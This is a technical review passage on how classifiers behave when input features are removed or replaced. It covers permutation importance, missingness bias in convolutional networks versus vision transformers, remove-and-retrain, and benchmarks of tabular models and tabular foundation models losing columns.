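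These results give the share of predictions that changed rather than the loss of accuracy, because the altered records have no true labels. If the test changes a 30-year-old clerk's age to 45, nobody knows what the clerk would earn, so a changed prediction may be an error or a reasonable response to the new age. This reason is weaker for the images, because a brighter sandal is still a sandal and the original labels could have been used. Without those labels, some of the conclusions are stronger than the evidence supports. Monteiro and Loubes write that brightness greatly improves the classification of bags, but they measured how many images the network labelled as bags, which would also rise if it misclassified shirts as bags.

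Unlike deletion, the test also measures sensitivity to a general drift, such as one caused by a miscalibrated sensor. Adding the same amount to everyone's age preserves all the differences between people, so the model loses no information about who is older. The test can therefore miss heavy reliance on a feature altogether. In the three-feature example, adding 0.5 to feature 1 changes no prediction under equal weights, although scrambling that feature lowers accuracy by 12.8 points. The altered data are also not always as realistic as Monteiro and Loubes suggest. When the test shifts only age, people grow older without their education or marital status changing to match.

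Different methods can rank different features first. Monteiro and Loubes trained XGBoost on Adult Income and compared several measures. Averaged SHAP values, which measure how far each feature moves individual predictions, ranked marital status first. A count of how often each feature appears in the trees ranked age first. Their own method, which measures how the predictions respond when everyone's value for a feature changes together, had pointed to education. They consider their result the more reasonable explanation for a whole population, but they had no independent record of what the model relied on. None of the three methods measures how much accuracy the model would lose without a feature.

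## The objection that the loss comes from the replacement value

When a classifier mislabels an image that has been partly painted over, it may have lost evidence it needed, but the altered image may also be unlike any in its training data. Black patches, zeros and shuffled columns all produce such out-of-distribution inputs. Training didn't cover these inputs, so the model can get them wrong even when most of the evidence is still there. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Their ResNet-50 had not learned this, and its accuracy fell sharply on images that retrained networks still classified fairly well.

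How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a camera's dead pixels turn black, the deployed network will receive black pixels, and the resulting errors are real whatever their cause. The objection applies when someone treats the accuracy loss as a measure of what the model relies on or how much information the deleted features held.

### Shuffled columns and impossible rows

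Permutation importance looks safe because every replacement is a real value from the shuffled column, but that value may not fit the rest of the row. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. After shuffling, it has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. (This is Giles Hooker. Sara Hooker led the ResNet-50 study. Zhou joined as a third author for the version published in 2021.)

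Hooker and Mentch tested the idea on simulated data, where they knew the correct order of importance. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Every feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the features were independent, linear regression, random forests and neural networks all ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9 and kept the weights the same. The forests and neural networks now ranked these two above features 3, 4 and 5, which have the same weight, and often above feature 9, which has a weight of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly.

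For a linear model with fitted weight $\hat\beta_j$, shuffling feature $j$ raises the total squared error on average by

$$2\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2,$$

which depends only on the feature's own weight and spread. Correlation with other features has no effect, because a straight line fitted to a truly linear relationship stays correct where there are no data. Forests and neural networks have no such guarantee.

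A smaller simulation shows how a forest goes wrong. The outcome depends only on feature 1, but feature 2 closely follows it, so the training cases lie along a diagonal from low-low to high-high. Shuffling feature 2 creates cases with a low feature 1 and a high feature 2, in a corner with no training data. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same box as the new case. Some boxes that cover the corner also include low-low cases, which have the right outcome, while others include high-high cases, which have the wrong one. The forest's prediction therefore changes, and feature 2 appears important although it has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks failed differently, in that a hundred networks trained on data of this kind made similar predictions along the diagonal, but their predictions varied more and more away from it.

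The resulting errors can be very large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms (products of pairs of features) to 506 records of Boston house prices. Shuffling the column for land zoned for large plots increased the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average price for every house, which uses no features at all, would give a squared error of only about 84. Lost information therefore cannot explain more than 84 of the 220, and the rest must come from the model's behaviour on impossible rows.

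The same model also distorted the results of SHAP, the Shapley-averaging tool. For a house worth $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, but SHAP attributed $448,000 to the tax column. The model had predicted a price of about minus $1 million for one of the artificial rows used to compute that figure.

A random forest fitted to the same data showed little distortion, probably because a forest averages prices it has seen and so cannot predict one outside their range. Plain linear regression was unaffected in one study, while linear regression with interactions was affected most in the other. The size of the problem depends on how a model extrapolates beyond its training data, which testers cannot infer from its accuracy on ordinary test cases.

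### Blacked-out images

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied the same problem in images. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, removed more and more of the patches, and compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every position, so they painted the removed patches black. ViT-S is a vision transformer. It converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and then relates the tokens to one another through self-attention. Self-attention accepts any number of tokens, so they left out the tokens of the removed patches, a method called token dropping.

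When some patches of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. ViT-S classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug.

Across 10,000 test images with half the patches missing at random, ResNet-50's predictions again shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call this shift missingness bias. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes, as they were for complete images. A photograph covered in black squares looks something like a crossword, which suggests that ResNet-50 was classifying the mask. If it had only lacked evidence, it would probably have confused similar animals or objects instead.

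Individual predictions also changed when the researchers removed the least salient patches first, which were mostly background. They used a standard ResNet-50's saliency map as a rough guide to relevance. ResNet-50 changed its predictions rapidly, while ViT-S kept its original ones with large parts of the image missing. The researchers also measured how closely each changed prediction was related to the original in WordNet, a database that organizes concepts by meaning. With a quarter of the image black, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the old ones, while ViT-S's were usually still related.

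Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks on images with a random half of the patches removed. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its predictions until many more patches were removed than the original did, while the retrained ViT-S behaved almost the same as before. Both versions of ResNet-50 received the same remaining patches, so most of the original's changed predictions must have occurred because it had not been trained on images with black patches. The test counts changed predictions rather than errors, so a network also scores better for keeping a wrong prediction.

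Filling the patches with the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel gave similar results. Blurring the patches caused less bias, but the blurred patches still contained information, and people could roughly recognise an image that was blurred all over. The bias also appeared in VGG-16 and Inception-v3, two other convolutional networks, and was smaller when the patches were very large.

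Missingness bias can also make an explanation useless. LIME, a popular explanation method, switches parts of an image on and off many times and estimates how much each part contributes to the prediction. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight colours for the parts that were off. For ResNet-50, the parts LIME ranked as most important differed between colours almost as much as random selections would.

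They then used a pixel-flipping test, which deletes the patches that an explanation ranks highest and records how soon the prediction changes. The prediction should change sooner with a good explanation than with a random ranking. ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate with its own explanations, explanations made for other networks and random rankings. For ViT-S, its own explanations clearly worked best. ResNet-50's own explanations also worked best once the network had trained with missing patches, so the test had failed because of the black patches and not because there were no important patches for LIME to find.

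### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most of these experiments treated ResNet-50 and ViT-S differently. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of network with black patches, using a method called PatchDrop that sets a chosen share of an image's patches to zero. With a random half of the patches at zero, ResNet-50 scored 0.1% on ImageNet, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, scored 70%. The larger DeiT-B fell only from 81.7% to 75.5%, and still scored 37% with 90% of the patches at zero.

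Another of their experiments separates the effect of black pixels from that of lost content. They shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-by-224 frame. The whole scene was visible in less detail, and about two-thirds of the input was black. DeiT-S scored 62.9% and ResNet-50 scored 5.4%. Both networks lost the same detail, so that loss cannot account for most of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy.

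Naseer and colleagues also checked whether the transformers did well only because the black squares lined up with their patches. The transformers stayed far ahead when the squares were shifted off the patch grid or when single pixels were blacked out instead. The gap narrowed considerably when much larger squares covered most of the image, presumably because the object was no longer visible.

They attribute the transformers' advantage to self-attention. The deeper layers of DeiT-B concentrated attention on the visible patches. However, the DeiT models also had a different training recipe, which included CutMix. This method pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *MixPro*). DeiT, unlike the standard ResNet-50, had therefore learned from partly covered objects.

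*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) tested the effect of this recipe with adversarial patches, which cover part of an image with a texture chosen to cause errors. Each of DeiT's main augmentation methods improved ResNet-50's robustness, by 4.6% to 32.7%, and CutMix helped most. Adversarial patches differ from deletion, but *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports a similar effect for missing patches. Augmentations that remove patches and pre-training to reconstruct them both substantially improved ResNet-50 and ViT-S.

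The training recipe cannot be the whole explanation. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with only random crops and horizontal flips, without CutMix, and ViT-S was still much less biased than ResNet-50, even when given black patches. Dropping tokens helped ViT-S further. The two networks differed in other training settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-attention either.

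*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) made a fairer comparison by repeating the random PatchDrop test on matched pairs of newer networks. Each pair consisted of a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that adopts much of the design and training of modern transformers, and a Swin, a transformer that applies attention within local windows. Swin was only slightly more robust overall, though its lead grew when most of the image was missing. The result was the same in computer-generated scenes where one object gradually covered another. The study concludes that the difference between convolution and attention does not explain the large gap between ResNet and DeiT.

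Naseer and colleagues' own results only partly fit this. RegNetY, a stronger convolutional network than ResNet-50, did somewhat better than ResNet-50 but still far worse than even a small DeiT. So convolution itself is probably not the problem, but updating a convolutional network doesn't always solve it. ConvNeXt changed both the design and the training, so we can't tell from its results which mattered more.

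Transformers have a smaller advantage when the obstructions are real objects. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) compared networks on photographs in which other objects partly hid the one to identify. Transformers were the most accurate at every level of occlusion, but they were also the most accurate when nothing was hidden, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed between levels. At least part of their lead therefore comes from better recognition in general. A photograph of a tiger behind a branch is also much closer to the images networks are trained on than one covered by a grid of black squares, so ResNet-50's 0.1% is a poor guide to its accuracy on real obstructions.

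### Dropping tokens

Token dropping avoids the need to choose a replacement value. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the network still has the location of each remaining patch. An ordinary vision transformer is not trained on shortened lists of tokens, so dropping them could in principle cause its own errors. Jain and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that this effect is small, because training ViT-S with missing tokens barely changed how stable its predictions were.

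The method does not work on convolutional networks. If the region to remove doesn't line up with the patches, the tester has to drop every patch the region touches, which removes slightly too much. Some explanation methods fade a region out gradually, which is not possible here because a token can only be present or absent.

Token dropping is also the wrong test for many faults. A broken camera, for example, sends black pixels rather than a shorter list of tokens. A deployed system would have to detect which patches were bad before it could benefit from dropping them.

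### Plausible replacements

For other models, the tester can choose a replacement that fits the features that remain. In tables, this means drawing the new value from its distribution given the rest of the row, which avoids impossible combinations such as a pregnant man. Fisher and colleagues predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and add them back, but Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce values outside the feature's range. Their method first replaces each value with its rank and converts the ranks to a bell curve. It then predicts and shuffles in the same way and converts the result to the original scale, so no new value can fall outside the observed range. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if a bell-curve model (a Gaussian copula) describes how the features depend on one another.

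On the Boston data, this method reduced the importance of the zoning column from about 220 to 0.72 and the importance of the crime rate from about 95 to 0.65. But like any conditional measure, it does not count information that a feature shares with others, so some of the drop may be due to redundancy rather than extrapolation.

The simulated data with ten features show how large this effect can be on its own. Suppose the model is the true formula, so it makes no extrapolation errors. Feature 1 has a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with feature 2. Replacing a value that has variance $v$ with its mean adds $v$ to the average squared error. Replacing it with an independent random draw adds $2v$, because the draw also has variance $v$. For feature 1, $v$ is 1/12 when nothing else is known and about 0.017 when feature 2 is known.

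| Replacement for feature 1 | Increase in average squared error |
|---|---|
| Value from a random other row (shuffling) | 0.167 |
| Column mean | 0.083 |
| One random draw that fits the other features | 0.033 |
| Average over many such draws | 0.017 |

The same perfect model loses ten times as much accuracy in the first row as in the last, although feature 1 is equally absent in all four. So the replacement value affects the result even without extrapolation. A linear model refitted without feature 1 would also lose about 0.017, because feature 2 would take over most of feature 1's role. Averaging over plausible values therefore makes the original model as accurate as a retrained one here, as the missing-data theory predicts.

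It is hard to know which replacement values are plausible. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried knockoffs, which are artificial columns with the same relationships as the real ones. Knockoffs gave the zoning column an importance of 54, which is 75 times the figure from their other method. Both methods make the same bell-curve assumption and try to produce realistic rows, so a tester who used only one would have little idea how far to trust the result.

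In images, the equivalent is to fill a gap so that it blends in with its surroundings. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise. This hides the outline of the deleted area much better than a fixed colour does. But a filling that blends in also restores some of what the tester wanted to remove. More realistic filling is more likely to rebuild, say, a dog's ear from the rest of the dog, and the test then measures only the information that the ear alone contained.

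### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues answer this objection with remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a procedure for testing methods that rank an image's pixels by importance. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, so the network has seen the replacement value before it is tested. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the ranking identified informative pixels. They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks each time.

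In pixel-flipping, which involves no retraining, three common ranking methods (gradient heatmaps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) all seemed to work, because accuracy fell quickly when their top pixels were removed. After retraining, all three did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. Two methods that average over many noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar result on CIFAR-10, where retrained networks kept their full accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed using integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a third method.

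However, retraining introduces a new source of error, because the network can learn from the shape of the deleted area. If a ranking method marks the outline of a bird, the mean-coloured hole is bird-shaped, and the network can still infer the label from it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy* calls this class information leakage and finds that the masks alone hold almost as much information about the class as the altered images do. Leakage makes retrained accuracy too high, so a method that finds exactly the right pixels can get a poor score. It doesn't affect the 63.53% accuracy that networks reached with a random 90% of pixels missing, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

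A retrained classifier's accuracy also depends heavily on how the missing pixels are arranged. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* compared deleting randomly scattered pixels with deleting one randomly chosen rectangle of the same area in photographs of 200 bird species.

| Share of image removed | Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels | Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
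| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A scattered pixel usually has a remaining neighbour of nearly the same colour, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird from a photo. The rectangle would therefore look like a far better explanation, even though neither kind of deletion uses any knowledge of the model. This is why blurry importance maps, which produce solid areas, score better under remove-and-retrain. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, but it improved the average remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD fills in deleted pixels more naturally, but blurring still improved its score in 78 of 81.

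The more basic objection to ROAR is that a retrained model is a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels held the same information. They expect that removing more and more pixels will eventually expose such duplicates.

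This defence is weakest for networks that rely on one of several sufficient clues. For example, given images that joined a digit to a photograph, Shah and colleagues' networks used only the digit, although one of them could learn the task almost as well from the photographs. Judged by a remove-and-retrain test, the digit would therefore hardly matter, which is correct for the dataset but badly wrong for the network. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, draws the same distinction between deletion without retraining, which measures one particular model, and ROAR, which is more an indicator of the features that matter in the dataset.

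Hooker and Mentch's bike-rental example has the same ambiguity. A forest predicted the number of rentals per hour from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in the trained forest, but low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. They present this difference as a practical consequence of misleading permutation scores. But the first forest may have relied on temperature, while the second used other columns that carry much the same information. The two rankings alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from extrapolation.

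### Which test answers which question

Much of the disagreement disappears once the tester says what the result is for.

| Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Give the deployed model the value that a real fault would produce | How many errors will this fault cause? |
| Shuffle a column | How much accuracy would the model lose if this column's values were attached to the wrong rows? |
| Drop tokens | What does this transformer predict from the patches that remain? |
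| Draw plausible values given the other features | How much does this model use information that only this feature supplies? |
| Average predictions over plausible values | How well can this model do without the feature if the gap is filled carefully? |
| Remove and retrain | How well could a new model of the same kind do with what remains? |

A test of a real fault should include out-of-distribution inputs, even though they are a flaw in a test of what a model relies on. A stuck sensor also produces impossible rows, and replacing its readings with plausible values would hide errors that its owner needs to know about. If the original model makes many errors under the fault and a retrained model makes few, the owner should replace the model or improve how the system fills in the missing readings. If both models make many errors, only restoring the sensor or finding another source of the same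 information will help.

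## How much accuracy classifiers of tabular data lose when columns disappear

Developers usually pick a model by its clean accuracy. When columns may later disappear without warning, this is sound only if the best model on complete inputs is still among the best when some columns are missing. The three-feature example shows that it may not be, since two classifiers that agreed on every complete input differed by five points of accuracy when feature 2 was missing. Researchers disagree about how often this happens with real tables.

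TabFSBench, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, measures how much performance models lose when columns disappear, using 12 public datasets. Four datasets have two classes, four have more than two, and four have a numeric target. They range from 150 to over 80,000 rows and from 4 to 54 columns. The main results cover 24 models: three that add up the outputs of many decision trees (LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost), 18 neural networks, and three methods built on large language models. Of the language-model methods, Llama3-8B reads each row as a written list of column names and values, while TabLLM and UniPredict are designed for tables.

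The researchers train each model with all columns present. They then delete columns from the test data one at a time, in random order, from most to least correlated with the label, or from least to most correlated. They fill each deleted column with its training mean, or with its most frequent value if the column is categorical.

TabFSBench fills missing columns with their means, which can hurt accuracy less than other replacements. In a side test on heart-disease data with about half the columns missing, a plain neural network scored 80.3% with means, 63.9% with zeros (the default for most such networks), and 58.5% with random values. Llama3-8B scored higher when the prompt left out the missing columns (72.0%) than when it listed their means (67.7%). TabFSBench therefore measures how models perform when someone has noticed the missing columns and filled them sensibly. A network may do much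 worse if its software substitutes zeros without warning.

The benchmark reports the relative change in accuracy. On its electricity data, the task is to predict whether the price in New South Wales is above or below its average over the past 24 hours. LightGBM scored 83.8% with all eight columns and, averaged over random choices, 57.9% with four of them:

$$\Delta = \frac{0.579 - 0.838}{0.838} = -0.309.$$

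LightGBM lost 25.9 percentage points, or 31% of its accuracy. That left it close to the 57.2% accuracy of always guessing the more common class on this dataset.

### Does the better model stay better?

The table shows the average relative loss on the four two-class datasets for ten of the models, with their ranks among all 24.

| Model | Rank, all columns | Loss, one fifth removed | Rank | Loss, three fifths removed | Rank |
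|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA (neural, compares rows) | 1 | 16.1% | 22 | 30.1% | 24 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 2 | 3.5% | 1 | 15.5% | 5 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 3 | 7.6% | 13 | 26.1% | 23 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 5 | 6.5% | 10 | 24.9% | 22 |
| Llama3-8B (language model) | 6 | 4.5% | 4 | 17.6% | 13 |
| TabPFN (pre-trained on artificial tables) | 7 | 4.8% | 5 | 16.5% | 12 |
| SAINT (neural) | 8 | 1.6% | 2 | 7.2% | 2 |
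| TabLLM (language model for tables) | 9 | 2.2% | 7 | 5.6% | 3 |
| Plain neural network | 13 | 2.4% | 9 | 10.7% | 6 |
| UniPredict (language model for tables) | 15 | 1.9% | 3 | 5.8% | 1 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models with higher clean accuracy tend to do better after columns disappear. CatBoost fits this pattern well, but ModernNCA is an exception. ModernNCA predicts from the training rows most similar to the new one. When a column is fixed at its mean, those are probably rows with average values in that column, regardless of the new row's true value. TabR, another network that looks up similar rows, fell from 4th to 14th place when a fifth of the columns were missing.

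The next table uses the published ranks to give the rank correlation between the order of the models with all columns and their order after columns are deleted. A value near 0 means that the first order does not help predict the second.

| Columns removed | Two classes | More than two classes | Predicting a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 60% | −0.02 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
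| 80% | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The conclusion holds for predicting numbers, and for the datasets with more than two classes as long as most columns remain. For two-class tasks, it holds only weakly when a fifth of the columns are missing, and when two fifths are missing, clean accuracy is nearly useless for choosing a model. Each column of this table is based on only four datasets, so the differences between kinds of task may come from the particular datasets.

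Losing a single column can also reverse the ranking of two models. On the heart-disease data, which has 11 columns, CatBoost's accuracy was 87.9% and TabPFN's was 86.2% with every column present. With one random column missing, TabPFN led by 85.9% to 85.1%, and with five missing it led by 80.3% to 74.7%. Much of the difference comes from the column most correlated with the label. Without it, CatBoost fell to 66.3% and TabPFN only to 81.7%.

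Cheng and colleagues define robustness as the relative loss in performance. By that measure, models that performed better on clean data tended to be less robust, although they conclude that clean performance and robustness go together. With a fifth of the columns removed, the five best two-class models lost between 3.5% and 16.1%, and the five worst lost between 0.9% and 1.8%. NODE, a neural network that imitates decision trees, lost the least, 0.9%, but it ranked 22nd before the deletion and 23rd after it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some models lost little because their clean performance was weak.

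On regression tasks, NODE's error rose by an average of only 0.9% when every column was fixed at one value. A model then gives the same answer for every case, and the typical error of a constant answer can't be smaller than the standard deviation of the outcomes. So even with all the columns, NODE's predictions were on average hardly better than a well-chosen constant. CatBoost's error rose by 167% because it had been making good predictions, and it still ranked first with three fifths of the columns gone.

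A loss may not show up in accuracy when one class is much more common. On the credit data, five neural networks, including SAINT, scored exactly 69.5% at every level of random deletion, presumably because they classified every applicant into the larger class. The benchmark counts this as zero loss, but SAINT's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.732, which is fairly good, to 0.500, which is no better than chance. The accuracy of TabNet, another neural network, rose on the same data from 52.5% with no columns missing to 69.5% with every column missing, which counts as a 32% gain in its two-class average.

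In the credit results, the tree models and TabPFN also appear to have been tested on different applicants from most of the neural networks, so small differences in rank on this dataset mean little. With every column constant, the first group scored 72.3% and the second 69.5%, but both scores should equal the share of the larger class among the test cases.

### Whether correlation with the label predicts the damage

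Cheng and colleagues also conclude that performance loss grows linearly with the importance of the deleted columns. They measure importance by summing the correlations between the deleted columns and the label, and across all the datasets this sum has a correlation of 0.74 with the relative loss.

Part of this comes from the method. Deleting more columns raises the sum and usually lowers accuracy, so the two would be related even if every column mattered equally. Cheng and colleagues also ran a fairer test, deleting one column at a time. On average, the models lost more accuracy when the missing column correlated more strongly with the label.

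On the electricity data, the rule holds for the strongest column but fails after that. The table shows LightGBM's area under the ROC curve, which is 0.913 with all columns.

| Deleted column's correlation with the label | LightGBM without it |
|---|---|
| 0.379 (strongest) | 0.485 |
| 0.334 (second strongest) | 0.911 |
| −0.006 (weakest) | 0.817 |

The column with almost no correlation with the label mattered far more than the column with the second-highest correlation. Pearson's correlation, used here, measures only the straight-line relationship between one column and the label. A column with a correlation near zero can still be valuable because its relationship with the label is curved or because it changes what the other columns mean. A highly correlated column can also be redundant given the other columns. A developer who used correlations to decide which sensors need a backup would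 leave this model's second most important column unprotected.

Low correlation is sometimes a good sign that a column can be dropped. On the credit data, CatBoost's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.3% after it lost the seven least correlated of the 20 columns. The gain is small and comes from a dataset of only 1,000 applicants, but it fits the older finding that uninformative columns can harm tabular models.

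### Results with every column deleted

TabLLM and UniPredict lost only 8.0% and 9.4% of their accuracy on the two-class datasets when all the columns were removed, even though a model with no columns can't tell one case from another and should be guessing. Cheng and colleagues nonetheless count such small losses as a strength and suggest further work on language models for tables.

One possible explanation is that these models were poor to begin with. If the larger class makes up a share $p$ of the test cases, a constant answer is right at most that often. A model that loses a share $\ell$ of its accuracy when it loses every column must then have had a clean accuracy of

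$$A(0) \le \frac{p}{1-\ell}.$$

On the credit data, TabLLM's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 57.5%. Always guessing the larger class would be more accurate than either result.

It can't explain the electricity results. There $p$ is 57.2%, so a model that loses 8% can have started with a clean accuracy of at most 62%. TabLLM started at 92.5% and still scored about 85% with every column supposedly deleted. The area under the ROC curve should be 0.5 for any model that treats all cases alike. It was 0.5 for nearly all the other models, but about 0.84 for TabLLM and 0.80 for UniPredict. Information about the individual cases must still have reached these two models, perhaps because the columns were not deleted from the text that describes each row.

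Similar results appear elsewhere in the benchmark:

- On an additional dataset called nomao, which asks whether two business listings describe the same place, several networks without any columns settled at 71.3%, evidently the share of the larger class. LightGBM scored 89.0% with all 118 columns nominally deleted.
- Cheng and colleagues also tried software that generates new columns to make up for lost ones. With it, CatBoost scored about 83% on the heart data after the loss of every original column, compared with 46.4% without it. The new columns must have contained values computed from the old ones, which a real outage would take away too.

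On the nomao dataset, TabLLM's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 32.9%, the largest drop of any model tested on it. Its apparent robustness therefore depends on the dataset, and possibly on how completely the test deleted the columns. TabLLM and UniPredict have the best average ranks in the benchmark, 3.3 and 2.9, ahead of CatBoost's 4.8. But if information from deleted columns still reached the models when every column was deleted, it probably also did when only some were, so these ranks are weak evidence that language models are more robust to missing columns.

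### How much of the loss is lost information

To estimate the accuracy achievable by retraining without the missing columns, Cheng and colleagues also trained models on the reduced data. These models consistently did better than the originals, so part of every loss occurred because the original models did not make full use of the columns that remained.

On the electricity dataset, LightGBM averaged 57.9% accuracy with four random columns missing, while DANets, a neural network also trained on all eight columns, averaged 70.6%. The remaining columns therefore supported an accuracy of at least 70.6%, so missing information can account for at most about 13 of the 26 points LightGBM lost. At least about 13 points came from how LightGBM responded to columns fixed at their means.

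Some of that failure may be easy to repair. When Cheng and colleagues deleted all but the most informative column, LightGBM's accuracy was 60.2% and the plain neural network's was 74.7%. Yet the two models ranked the cases about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.781 for LightGBM and 0.778 for the network. Fixing the other seven columns had apparently shifted LightGBM's scores in one direction, which put many cases on the wrong side of the cut-off. A new cut-off, chosen on old labelled data with the same columns blanked out, should recover most of the 15-point difference without retraining.

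This doesn't always keep LightGBM accurate. Without its most informative column it scored 48.0%, worse than guessing the larger class, and its area under the ROC curve was below 0.5. Several neural networks scored around 64% with the same seven columns. Trees may be especially vulnerable because each test on a column fixed at one value sends every case down the same branch, which can leave whole sections of a tree unused. CatBoost also consists of trees, but it lost less on average than the other two across the two-class datasets at every level of deletion. It had no consistent advantage on the other kinds of task, and when predicting numbers it lost more than both.

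### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is one of a newer group of models called tabular foundation models. Developers train such a network once, on a large collection of artificial or real tables. A user then supplies labelled rows as context along with the new cases, and the network predicts the missing labels without further training. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets and finds that open tabular foundation models match or beat the alternatives on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional neural networks still lead on larger tables and when the test cases come from new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data.

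Those results are with all columns present. Cheng and colleagues' main comparison used the first version of TabPFN, though they have since added the second version to their online leaderboard. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (Perciballi, Fall and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent release of TabPFN and three other foundation models (TabICL, TabDPT and ContextTab) against a random forest and XGBoost.

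The six datasets record which gut microbes each person carries, and the task is to distinguish patients with cirrhosis, inflammatory bowel disease, obesity or type 2 diabetes from controls. Each dataset has 54 to 344 people and 381 to 572 columns, one per species. Each column gives that species' share of the sample, so each row adds up to 1. Different laboratories detect different species, so a new patient's data may lack a column that is in the reference data.

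The researchers left the labelled context rows complete and deleted up to half of the species from the new cases, starting with the most abundant. They then rescaled each row to add up to 1 again. If a species that made up 40% of a sample is deleted, another that made up 3% appears to make up 5%. Deleting one column therefore changes all the others, whereas a failed thermometer leaves the other columns unchanged. The paper does not specify what the models received in place of a deleted species.

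Most of the effects were mild, except for inflammatory bowel disease, where every model got steadily worse as more species were removed. TabDPT lost the most, 13 points of area under the ROC curve, followed by the random forest and TabPFN. At the highest level of deletion, about 55% of the predictions for this disease changed. On the larger cirrhosis dataset, that share stayed below 15% for every model. Perciballi and colleagues conclude that robustness to lost species depended more on how the disease signal is spread across species than on the type of model.

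Clean performance again did not reliably predict how much a model would lose. TabPFN had the best clean result for inflammatory bowel disease, 91.8, and was among the three models that lost the most. But TabDPT lost more, even though its clean result was only 80.2, so weak models did not have small losses here as they did in TabFSBench.

Perciballi and colleagues protected the most informative species from deletion to test the effect of a changed table rather than of lost evidence. Their way of choosing those species works against this aim. They removed species in order of importance, retrained a random forest each time, and protected those they could remove before its score dropped by three points. A forest trained without any of the protected species therefore scored almost as well as one trained with all of them, so the unprotected species together held most of the same information. For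 inflammatory bowel disease, they protected only three of 443 species, so lost information could explain much of the decline there.

On one dataset, of 96 European women, some with type 2 diabetes, deleting columns raised the random forest's score by an average of 7.4 points and XGBoost's by 5.9. The researchers suggest that both models had overfitted to abundant species that were mostly noise. The size of the gain is very uncertain because the dataset is so small that the random forest's clean score varied by about 10 points between test folds. Even with the gain, the random forest stayed below TabICL's clean score of 81.9.

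Wrong values did more harm than absent ones. In a separate test, the researchers filled the unprotected columns with other people's values from the dataset instead of zeros. No model improved under any setting, and TabDPT lost up to 32 points. The random forest and XGBoost lost much less than TabDPT, TabICL and ContextTab. For a laboratory, this suggests that a contaminated or mislabelled measurement would harm these models' predictions more than a missing one.

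Other evidence on TabPFN is less direct. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, widened an artificial table from 4 to 512 columns by adding random ones. TabPFN's performance stayed high, and it continued to concentrate on the two columns that carried the signal. This shows that TabPFN can disregard useless columns, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle losing a useful one. A model that concentrates on two columns could lose much of its accuracy if either were missing.

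Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model with built-in indicators for missing values. When a column is missing only from the new cases, the complete labelled rows contain no examples of missing values, so the network has to rely on its earlier training on artificial tables.

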